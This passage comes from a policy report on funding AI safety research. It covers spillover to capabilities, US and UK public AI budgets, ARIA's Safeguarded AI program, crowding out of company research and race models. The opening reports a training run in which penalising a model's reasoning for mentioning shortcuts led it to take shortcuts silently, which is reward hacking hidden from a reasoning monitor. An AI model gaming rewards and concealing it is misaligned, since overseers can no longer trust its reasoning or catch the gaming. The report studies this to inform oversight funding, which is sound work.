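If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%.

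In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, because models can also learn to do that in ordinary training.

Google presented the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also gives a funder reason to pay for measures of what a model does, such as inspections of the finished code, and to keep those measures out of training. MASK's developers similarly keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to guard against models learning the test.

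### Comparing benefits and spillovers

A funder that rejected every project that might advance capabilities would exclude some of the most useful safety research. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, as they did with RLHF.

Research on supervising AI systems that know more than their human judges has the same problem. *Safetywashing* lists the argument that people can't safely use superhuman AI without some way to check its work, and the counterargument that developers will need the same methods to train such AI, so the research removes an obstacle to building it. Both could be right, in which case a rule of zero spillover would give up the safety benefit entirely.

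A better approach is to compare how much a project helps each side. Ren and colleagues define differential progress as an improvement that helps safety disproportionately, which allows for some capability gain. Let $a$ be the amount of ordinary safety research that would do as much for safety as the project does, and let $c$ be the equivalent for capabilities. The net benefit is

$$N = a - \lambda c,$$

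where $\lambda$ is the amount of safety research needed to make up for one dollar of capability research. Suppose that three proposals each cost \$1 million and have these effects, in millions of dollars' worth of ordinary research:

| Proposal | Safety ($a$) | Capability ($c$) | Ratio ($a/c$) | Net benefit if $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous biology requests | 1 | 0 | No limit | 1 |
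| Assistant for human judges | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Larger X-ray model | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | −4.5 |

A strict screen accepts only the filter, but the assistant is the better choice unless $\lambda$ is above 2.5. The ratio is useful for rejecting the X-ray model but less useful for ranking the other two, because a harmless project has an unlimited ratio even if it achieves almost nothing.

The pace test sets $\lambda$ at $S/K$, which is 1 if the ministry compares itself with public research that is evenly split. If it compares itself with world spending, $\lambda$ is 1/800 in the worked example. At that value, even the X-ray model has a small positive net benefit, and the ministry should mostly choose the projects that do the most for safety. The ministry still needs a separate check for the rare technique that could advance the whole frontier.

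Nobody knows $a$ and $c$ when an application arrives, so the first estimates will be rough. Once there are results, researchers can apply the method to a fixed set of models and measure how much the safety score changes ($\Delta s$) and how much the capability score changes ($\Delta c$). If one more point of capability usually comes with $\beta$ points of safety, the gain beyond the normal trend is

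$$D = \Delta s - \beta\,\Delta c.$$

If $\beta$ is 5, a method that adds 12 points of safety and 1 of capability is 7 points above the trend. One that adds 12 points of safety and 3 of capability is 3 points below it, although an applicant could advertise the same safety gain for either method.

These measurements are inexpensive compared with the grants. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced graphics chips for their whole study. Assuming \$4 an hour, that would cost around \$4,000, plus staff time and other expenses. They also published their data, so researchers can compare a new benchmark with the existing ones relatively cheaply.

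Researchers may not keep up such comparisons on their own. Ren and colleagues report that early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. They expect the same pressure on any popular benchmark where a bigger model can raise the score, so they prefer benchmarks with the control built in, such as the calibration measure that leaves out accuracy. A funder can also make the comparison a condition of the grant and require researchers to publish both scores.

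## How do public programs divide their money today?

Rules for screening safety proposals apply only to money a government has already set aside for safety. Governments spend far more of their AI money on computers, chips, datasets and stakes in companies, and that spending also affects whether safety advances faster than capabilities.

The figures below come from recent American and British announcements and fall into four groups. Capability money pays for stronger or cheaper AI, including the computers that run it. Safety money pays for research on how AI systems behave and for testing them. Protection money pays for defenses against people who misuse AI, such as faster detection of engineered pathogens. Items that serve several aims or have too little detail to sort count as unclear.

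### American spending

The largest American figure is \$5 billion for AI in science, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pledged at a hearing in July 2026. *U.S. pledges \$5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, datasets and research facilities. It counts as capability money because better scientific datasets and facilities make AI more capable, although some of it will only help scientists use existing models. Kratsios also told the hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so the \$5 billion may partly replace spending on other science.

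NSF is also putting \$380 million into a national network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). This funding is hard to classify because both people and AI systems could run experiments in the laboratories. The \$380 million may overlap with the \$5 billion.

The safety figures are much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the main federal body for testing advanced AI. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at about \$15 million, a third of it from a loan. The president requested \$27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need \$84 million a year to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, such as testing whether models help with bioweapons and whether foreign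 models contain backdoors. IFP calculates that CAISI would get \$850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on this work as Britain does.

The other safety program is the new AI Forge, which is for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. NSF runs it with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and announced it without giving a budget.

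### British spending

Britain's announcements are more detailed. Highways Magazine reports that the June 2025 spending review gave the government's AI action plan £2 billion for the four years from 2026–27. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists £240 million of this for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. Up to £500 million goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, which the science department, DSIT, set up in November 2025 to back British AI companies. That leaves about £1.26 billion for a 20-fold expansion of public AI computing, courses and fellowships, and the use of AI in public services. The computing money supports capability, but there is no full breakdown, so the whole remainder counts as unclear.

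A £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan followed in June 2026. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, £120 million for developing new chips, £45 million for training engineers and up to £150 million for a fund that invests in hardware companies. It also lists £18 million for hardware security research, but this is meant to help companies deploy AI hardware at scale as well as securely, so it is unclear whether it counts as safety spending. Some of the supercomputer money may overlap with the computing money in the 2025 settlement.

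In October 2026 the finance minister, John Healey, announced another package. Reuters' *UK government sets out \$800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at around £600 million, most of it for defense against health and security threats from AI. On Budget day Healey added a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and local authorities. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives the new total as more than £700 million. The published items come to £685 million:

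- Safety gets £160 million. The AI Security Institute receives £120 million on top of its earlier £240 million, and the unit for rogue AI agents receives the other £40 million.
- Protection gets £319 million. As HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) explains, £100 million of this is for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Cyber defense receives £154 million, which includes the money for public services.
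- Capabilities get £138 million. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, lists £60 million for investing in AI companies, £60 million for buying research and development from them and £18 million for a chip design academy.
- The unclear lines come to £68 million. They consist of £30 million for regional AI partnerships, £23 million for research on AI's economic effects and £15 million for a prize for using AI to solve public policy problems.

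OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical support. The total excludes this support because it is private and mostly in kind.

Some of the funding for protection also pays for AI development. The government's new National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity. Another new center will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, a skill that attackers also want. If the £130 million for these two projects were counted as capability funding, protection's share of the package would fall from 47% to 28%.

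Besides research, the AI Security Institute spends its money on testing new models before and after release and helping to develop technical standards. It also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. These grants are the closest British equivalent to the safety grants in the worked example, but they are small compared with the Institute's own budget.

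### How large is the safety share?

The table lists the main public commitments as of early December 2026. They cover different periods, so their sum is what governments have announced, not what they spend in a year.

| Country | Announced | Line | Amount | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | July 2026 | AI in science | \$5 billion | Capability |
| US | By August 2026 | Remotely programmable laboratories | \$380 million | Unclear |
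| US | Fiscal year 2026 | CAISI | \$15 million a year | Safety |
| US | 2026 | AI Forge | Not stated | Safety |
| UK | June 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240 million | Safety |
| UK | June 2025 | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Capability |
| UK | June 2025 | Rest of the AI action plan | £1.26 billion | Unclear |
| UK | June 2026 | AI Hardware Plan, without security research | £1.07 billion | Capability |
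| UK | June 2026 | Hardware security research | £18 million | Unclear |
| UK | October 2026 | AI Security Institute (additional) and rogue-agent unit | £160 million | Safety |
| UK | October 2026 | Biosecurity and cyber defense | £319 million | Protection |
| UK | October 2026 | Company investment, procurement and chip academy | £138 million | Capability |
| UK | October 2026 | Regional partnerships, economic research and prize | £68 million | Unclear |
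| UK (ARIA) | 2024 | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Safety |
| UK (ARIA) | By September 2026 | Scaling Inference Lab | £50 million | Capability |

The American safety share depends mostly on how quickly agencies spend the \$5 billion and how much AI Forge costs, neither of which is known. If AI Forge costs nothing, CAISI's budget is 1.5% of the yearly total with the \$5 billion spread over five years, and 0.3% with all of it spent in one year. IFP puts the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project at roughly \$84 million. If AI Forge spent that much every year, which is probably generous, the safety share would rise to 9% on the five-year schedule and 2% on the one-year one.

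The British figures in the next table start from the 2025 settlement and the October package, which total £2.69 billion. They exclude ARIA, which has a separate budget.

| Way of counting | Safety | Protection | Capability | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As classified above | 15% | 12% | 24% | 49% |
| Unclear lines left out | 29% | 24% | 47% | – |
| Unclear lines counted as capability | 15% | 12% | 73% | – |
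| The same, with the Hardware Plan added | 11% | 8% | 81% | – |
| The same, with UKRI's AI budget added | 7% | 6% | 87% | – |

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to UKPOL, an archive of political documents. This figure includes UKRI's work on DSIT's behalf, so the last row probably counts some money twice and treats any safety research that UKRI funds as capability research. The true safety share is therefore likely higher than 7%. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announces a £100 million contest for companies that use AI to improve public services. The table leaves this contest out because the Sovereign AI money may already include it.

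The AI Security Institute receives 90% of the £400 million counted as safety money in the first row. The safety share would be much lower if it included only research, and not testing or standards.

All of these shares are well above the worked example's break-even share of about 0.12%, which comes from comparing a program with world spending. Comparing a package with existing public money is a harder test, because a package with typical spillovers has to beat the share that safety already gets. The October package passes on its own, giving safety 23% compared with 12% in the 2025 settlement. But the Hardware Plan has no clearly identifiable safety money, and together the two 2026 announcements give safety 9%. If all the hardware money is new, the announcements moved British public spending slightly toward capabilities, even though most of the October headlines were about security.

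Canada's 2024 budget was more lopsided, with C\$2 billion for AI computing and C\$50 million for a safety institute. The European Union's best-known figure, €200 billion, is hard to compare with these because most of it is supposed to come from private investors. The European Commission announced its plan to mobilize that investment in February 2025, including €20 billion for very large computing centers.

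Money for protection doesn't count in the pace test, because a laboratory that detects pathogens doesn't make any AI system safer. It could matter a great deal for the arrival test, because if a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will arrive regardless, earlier detection and ready countermeasures would reduce the damage. Britain's £165 million for biosecurity would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would have some value even if the AI threat turned out to be small.

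### AI Forge and the effects of adoption

AI Forge is the American program that comes closest to pure safety research, but it also has a commercial aim. DARPA says the program's working hypothesis is that this research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". An NSF official said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities", although NSF's 2023 safety call had tried to screen out capability research.

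The DARPA program came out of the AI Action Plan. At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the 15 research challenges that resulted. University teams will work on them with access to the companies' models and large amounts of computing power. A nonprofit runs the forum that selects and funds the projects. DARPA has received nearly 130 responses from universities.

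Most of the challenges are recognizable safety problems. One is to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do in case the agent is untrustworthy. Another is to train models to detect when they are uncertain and pause for human input. A third is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.

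The challenge on evaluating AI for scientific discovery is closer to capability research. It aims to advance systems that plan and carry out research on a computer, in fields that include AI itself, and it calls for automated judges to assess their work. People need a way to check research they can't follow, but a developer could also use a dependable judge to train a better AI researcher. This challenge therefore seems the most likely to produce a spillover that changes how everyone trains models.

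DARPA says companies underfund these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, which is a good reason for public funding. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis about adoption, because companies should be willing to pay for research that makes customers buy more AI. Both can be true if every company would benefit from the research but none could keep the benefit to itself. In that case the program has high additionality. Funding work that companies can profit from on their own, such as making a coding agent more reliable, would have much less additionality.

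Faster adoption would probably do little to speed up capability research. Even an extra \$5 billion from customers would advance the frontier by only about two days, by the same calculation as for an early release.

The larger effect may be on how often AI fails in places where failure is dangerous. If people use a system $n$ times and each use has a probability $p$ of serious failure, the expected number of failures is $np$. Research that cuts $p$ by a fraction $q$ reduces total failures only if use grows by less than a factor of

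$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

If AI Forge halves the failure rate and agencies respond by tripling their use of AI, failures will rise by 50%. The extra use may still be worthwhile for what the systems accomplish, but the program would not have reduced harm.

AI Forge's effect on safety depends largely on whether agencies would adopt AI without it. DARPA starts from the premise that the military is already building AI into warfighting. If the military would deploy the same systems with or without AI Forge, the hypothesis that the research increases adoption is wrong, and the research makes those systems safer. If agencies are holding back because the systems are unreliable, the hypothesis is right, but the research would remove the safeguard that their caution provides. Participating agencies could find out which is closer to the truth by recording how many systems they deploy and how often those systems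 fail, starting before the first research results arrive.

CAISI would be a natural place to collect such records because it is a partner in the program. But IFP estimates that CAISI would be unable to collaborate with DARPA at all on \$26 million a year, and the administration requested only \$27 million for 2027.

### ARIA's two aims

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the clearest case of one budget with both aims. It funds risky research in many fields and gives its program directors a lot of freedom. The 2025 spending review gave it at least £1 billion, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Only part of that money is for AI.

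On the capability side, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes a program that began in 2024 and aimed to make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. Its director, Suraj Bramhavar, looked for approaches between computing and physics that other funders and companies struggled to support. The program first funded 12 projects. Some try to compute with noise and physical processes that ordinary chips are designed to suppress, and others improve how chips exchange data.

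A chip that performs well in a bench test may add little to a complete system, which also needs memory, networking, software, power and cooling. ARIA therefore put £50 million into the Scaling Inference Lab, where engineers install new hardware in full racks and compare it with commercial systems on real tasks. The Lab plans a new experimental rack every six months. The first tests older and cheaper graphics chips, the second combines different kinds of chips, and the third sends data between chips through optical switches. The Hardware Plan adds at least £20 million, bringing the Lab's public funding to at least £70 million. Even without counting the 12 original projects, that is more than the entire budget of ARIA's main AI safety program.

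ARIA's Scaling Trust program is harder to classify. It funds tools that would let AI agents acting for different people deal with one another securely. These tools could prevent fraud and accidents, but could also make it easier to deploy many more agents, much as AI Forge might.

The main safety program is Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. It originally set out to use powerful AI without having to trust it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) describes a secure facility where a frontier model stays contained while it helps to produce narrower systems that come with mathematical guarantees. For an electricity grid, this would work roughly as follows:

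1. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties.
2. They write a specification of acceptable behavior, for example that the chance of a blackout must stay below a certain limit.
3. The frontier model, still inside the facility, designs a system to control the grid and a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and only a system that passes can leave the facility.

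The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, only the checker, the model of the grid and the specification. However, if the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof does not protect against that failure.

DARPA's HACMS program had already shown that this work was possible in principle. It used mathematical proofs to secure software, and parts of that software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the human effort these proofs required grew quickly with the size of the system, so ARIA wanted AI to do most of the work. Its organizers also hoped that a few convincing demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI in critical uses only if it passed such checks.

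### The £18 million award

The plan needed a team to adapt frontier machine learning to this process. ARIA offered a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the program's budget, with unusually strict conditions. The team would have developed AI methods of global importance, and ARIA was concerned about the wrong people obtaining or controlling them.

The recipient had to be a nonprofit based in Britain. ARIA excluded companies and did not let universities host the work directly, because it didn't expect either to meet its governance and security standards. Either could create an affiliated nonprofit, but only if it had its own board and legal structure. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. The team had to work in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights (the learned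 numbers that make up a model) and algorithmic ideas.

Applicants also needed outside funders to commit at least £3.6 million, or 20% of ARIA's contribution, on condition that ARIA made the award. They could use up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organization. They had to explain, for instance, how they would keep its nonprofit features as permanent as possible, stop its inventions from passing to a company through a restructuring, and avoid encouraging a race at the expense of safety.

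One technical question, on additionality, required applicants to predict how much their measures of progress would improve over two years because of their own work, while accounting for general improvements in AI. ARIA eventually asked the same question about the whole award.

Applications were due on October 1, 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains why nobody received the money. Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear without ARIA's help, and that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

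Cancelling the competition was a sensible use of public money if Dalrymple's forecast was right. ARIA had not signed a contract, so it could stop at little cost. The decision shows the advantage of reviewing a plan shortly before committing most of the money, even after applicants have done a lot of work. However, the unsuccessful applicants bore some of the loss, and a funder that often cancels competitions at this stage may attract fewer good proposals.

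Because the award was cancelled, nobody tested its conditions. ARIA showed that a public funder can write such conditions into a funding call, but it isn't clear whether a nonprofit with independent governance, strong security and excellent researchers could have been set up for £18 million. Dalrymple doesn't give the conditions as a reason for stopping.

### What the revised program funds

ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised program thesis of May 2026, argues that AI agents can now write more software in an hour than a human team used to write in months, while people's ability to verify it hasn't kept up. Ammann, who now directs the program, wants to close that gap before the program ends in late 2027.

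The largest part of the program is an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write formal models and proofs in parallel. It includes a mathematical language for describing many kinds of systems, a database that checks each proof as it arrives, and ways for people to inspect the specifications. Another project studies who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. The rest of the program applies the tools to real problems, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

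According to Ammann, international agreement on checking powerful AI before deployment had also become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. Much of the program has moved from the safety group in the first table to the protection group. Verified firewalls would help even against a completely uncontrolled AI, but they would not make that AI behave better.

The program also became more open. The machine learning team would have kept its algorithms secret, but anyone will be able to use the toolkit. ARIA expects frontier AI companies to use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities", so a spillover is now part of the plan. The tools would supply hard problems for training models, and the proof checker would score the answers. The checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. ARIA expects both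 sides to benefit, since models that are better at proofs will make the toolkit more useful.

A good argument for accepting this spillover is that developers were already training models to write formal proofs in 2025, so ARIA's tools may add little to what companies would do on their own, while defenders of critical systems would get something the market has been slow to provide. But a large supply of problems with reliable scores is close to the kind of exceptional technique that could affect every developer at once. If models that practice on proofs also become better at other kinds of reasoning, the effect would go well beyond verified software. ARIA could test for this by training one copy of an open-weight model on its problems and comparing it, on unrelated tasks, with a copy that didn't get this training.

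### Does ARIA weigh its programs against each other?

ARIA's stated standards apply to each program separately. A program should change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to succeed without ARIA. A director could meet all of these standards while making a colleague's goal harder to reach. ARIA's account of the 2025 cancellation describes conversations about Safeguarded AI alone, and its account of Scaling Compute measures success by cost and performance. ARIA's leaders may compare the programs in private, but these public explanations include no such comparison.

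As a rough comparison, Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about \$79 million, enough to fund the world's safety research for 1.9 months at \$500 million a year. ARIA's AI programs would therefore pass the pace test if the hardware work is expected to bring the capability frontier forward by less than 1.9 months. If making AI 1,000 times cheaper to run would bring the frontier forward by two years, ARIA breaks even when the chance of success is about 8%. It would pass easily at 2% and fail at 20%. Bramhavar and his colleagues probably have a better idea of that chance than anyone outside ARIA.

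The calculation leaves out the chance that companies would have found the same hardware anyway. Cheaper computing also spreads capabilities to people who could not otherwise have afforded them, which the pace test does not measure. It also helps safety directly, because developers could afford to have a second model monitor everything the first one does. Safeguarded AI plans to use fleets of agents to search for proofs, which would be much easier if running them cost almost nothing.

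ARIA has also drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. When frontier models improved faster than expected, it dropped the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI because it expected companies to do the work anyway. Private investment in AI infrastructure grew rapidly over the same period, and ARIA responded by adding the Scaling Inference Lab. The two decisions may be consistent, since investors mostly paid for conventional hardware and ARIA keeps comparing its new technologies with the latest commercial systems. But those comparisons can't establish whether companies would have developed the new hardware themselves.

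The Lab could easily combine the two aims through its choice of tasks. Its engineers already test each rack on real workloads. They could add monitoring and proof checking to these tests, then give priority to hardware that cuts the cost of those two tasks more than the cost of training the next frontier model.

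## How do AI companies respond to public safety funding?

ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because it expected companies to do the work anyway. Public funding can also change what companies do. A company may cut its own safety research once the government pays for similar work, which economists call displacement or crowding out. The grant then adds less safety research than it pays for. A company may also respond to better safety methods by building riskier models sooner, in which case successful research reduces the danger by less than it otherwise would.

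### Which safety research do companies fund anyway?

Companies can cut only the research they already do, so public funding is most likely to displace their work in areas that they fund heavily. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Four areas accounted for 86% of them, with 31 papers on better use of human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities.

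Two papers covered safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. One covered model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful in order to test safety methods on them. No papers covered control or the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies could gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, help complying with regulation or more useful products. They expected these incentives to stay weak for research on model organisms, safety by design and the risks from interacting AI systems, so those areas may progress slowly without outside money.

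This count of papers is a rough guide to where public money would add most. It doesn't measure spending, and it may miss safety research that also improves products, which companies have a commercial reason not to publish. It is also more than two years old, so an area with no papers then may be busy now. Still, it suggests that a ministry can avoid both displacement and spillover by funding the areas companies neglect. Companies fund research on human feedback partly because it makes models more useful, as RLHF did, and they neglect other areas partly because those do little for their products.

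A busy area can still be worth funding. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability may suit universities particularly well, because much of it does not require the largest models. A neglected area can also attract more work for reasons unrelated to safety. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, for example, works on safety by design, and companies overtook part of that work by training their models to write proofs.

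### Does public money displace private research?

The best evidence comes from military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studies what companies spend on research after the government pays for research in their industry. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund industries that are already growing or ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at changes in military research budgets, which depend mostly on politics and war. American budgets rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, and such changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. They predicted how much military research money each industry would receive, based on national budgets and on how the United States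 and France had divided theirs among industries. They then estimated the effect of public funding using only the changes in funding that this prediction could explain.

A 10% increase in public funding led companies to spend about 5% to 6% more of their own money on research the following year. For the American aerospace industry in 2002, this implies that \$3.0 billion of public money drew in another \$1.9 billion from companies, or 64 cents per dollar. The central estimate of 5.2% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1% to 9%, but even the low end is an increase.

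Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A public contract can pay for a laboratory or for staff training that the company also uses in its own projects. It can help a company that has trouble raising money, and its results can help other firms in the industry. The opposite happens if public projects only hire researchers away from private ones.

AI safety may be closer to that opposite case. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, while the largest AI companies already have computers and can raise billions of dollars from investors. The study also has some other limits for a ministry that funds AI safety:

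- It measures the effect of public research carried out inside companies. Funding for universities and government laboratories had no significant effect on private research, although Moretti and colleagues included it only as a check on their main result. NSF's safety grants and AI Forge mostly pay university teams, so the closest finding for them is no clear effect in either direction.
- It counts all private research in an industry. An AI company that wins a safety contract could respond by spending more on capabilities, which would count as drawing in private money but would not help safety.
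- The percentages do not carry over to an industry where private money dwarfs public money. If governments paid for \$1 billion of research inside AI companies that spent \$400 billion of their own, a 10% increase in public funding would supposedly draw in about \$20 billion, or 200 dollars for each public dollar.

Moretti and colleagues also describe the earlier evidence on public research funding as mixed. Their study is a good reason not to assume that displacement always happens, but it doesn't estimate a displacement rate for AI safety.

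### How much difference would displacement make?

The ministry in the worked example gives out \$200 million a year in safety grants, and the world spends \$500 million a year on safety research. The table shows what the grants add under different company responses. The last row uses the aerospace figure only to illustrate the opposite of displacement, where companies respond to grants by spending more of their own money.

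| Companies' response to each public dollar | Net addition to safety research | Time the world would need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| No change | \$200 million | 4.8 months |
| Cut 30 cents | \$140 million | 3.4 months |
| Cut 90 cents | \$20 million | 15 days |
| Add 64 cents | \$328 million | 7.9 months |

The last column also gives the maximum time by which the program could advance the capability frontier and still pass the pace test. If 90 cents of each dollar is displaced, a single training technique that saved developers three weeks would make the program fail the test.

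Almost all of the damage comes from the lost safety research. Even if companies moved all \$180 million they saved into capability research, they would advance the frontier by about four hours.

Companies can't cut more than they spend, so public grants can displace only a little company spending in neglected areas. If companies together spend \$5 million a year on the risks of interacting AI systems, \$100 million in grants for that subject can displace at most \$5 million. In an area where companies spend \$150 million, they could in theory cut \$100 million in response to the same grants, offsetting them entirely.

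### Can cheaper safety lead to more risk?

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how, even if public research makes AI systems much easier to align and every company learns the method, the systems that companies deploy could be just as risky a few years later. Making an activity safer can lead people to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition between AI companies could cancel all of it, because a company that doesn't use its new margin of safety to build a stronger system may lose to one that does.

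How companies respond to a better safety method depends on how careful they already are. A careful company builds a less capable system than it could, and a better method lets it build a more capable one. A careless company is already building the most capable system it can, so the method just makes that system safer. Small safety improvements may therefore help most with careless companies, while only large improvements are certain to help with careful ones.

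Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages deployment, which can weaken or even reverse the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase in risk very unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under restrictive assumptions.

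Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much of the benefit of public safety funding might be lost. In one version of the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each lab chooses what share of its computing goes to capability research, while the share for safety research is fixed at 5%. A lab slows down only as long as another month of delay removes enough danger to justify falling further behind its rivals. More productive safety research leaves less danger for that month to remove, so the labs speed up.

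If safety research became 25% more productive and AI labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, so the probability would fall only to 66%. For productivity gains of 25% to 100%, this faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

That still leaves most of the benefit, at least in this scenario. Gan also fixes the labs' safety research at 5%, which rules out displacement. If companies offset 30% of a grant by cutting their own safety research, and then cancelled 30% of the remaining benefit by racing faster, about half of the original benefit would remain.

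### What if the government makes computing cheaper?

The capability side of a mixed program can also change how companies behave, because cheaper computing lets them do more of both kinds of research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$), which produces

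$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is the performance of the developer's AI, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly each improves with more computing. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

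A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. Each developer chooses the two amounts of computing that maximize its expected payoff after subtracting what it pays for them, given its rivals' choices.

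If a developer doubles both amounts, $s$ is multiplied by

$$2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}.$$

More computing therefore makes AI safer if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and more dangerous if it is above. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling all its computing, including what it uses for safety work, raises that chance to 91.5% if $\theta$ is 0.5 but lowers it to 88.3% if $\theta$ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they calculated how identical competitors would respond to a change in price.

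### Why can helping a careful developer backfire?

A ministry might offer cheap computing only to the developer it trusts most. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero whichever developer receives it, because the rivals can hardly compete any more and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety instead, since safety gets worse at first as the subsidy grows unless $\theta$ is low.

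Carefulness alone is not enough reason to subsidize an AI developer. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidizing the careful developer is better than subsidizing its rival if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of their race can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, subsidizing it often makes a disaster more likely.

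The reason is clearest if the careful developer is instead defined as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. When that developer gets cheaper computing, its rival falls behind and cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. Subsidizing the careless developer instead reduces its pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival gives up less safety to compete. In one example, the careful developer expected to lose twice as much from a disaster, and the subsidy halved the price of computing. Helping the careless developer was safer at every value of $\theta$, but with other numbers it was better to help the careful one.

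These results are less certain than mathematical proofs because Jensen and colleagues checked them by computer for many values, but not all. Developers in the model value safety only because they would lose money or the prize in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues point out that the warning does not apply to a developer that cares purely about safety, which is roughly what ARIA wanted from its nonprofit.

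Public computing budgets are also small compared with private spending. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, for example, has far too little money to make the leading companies uncompetitive, and probably too little to pressure them into skipping many safety precautions.

### Where the race models disagree

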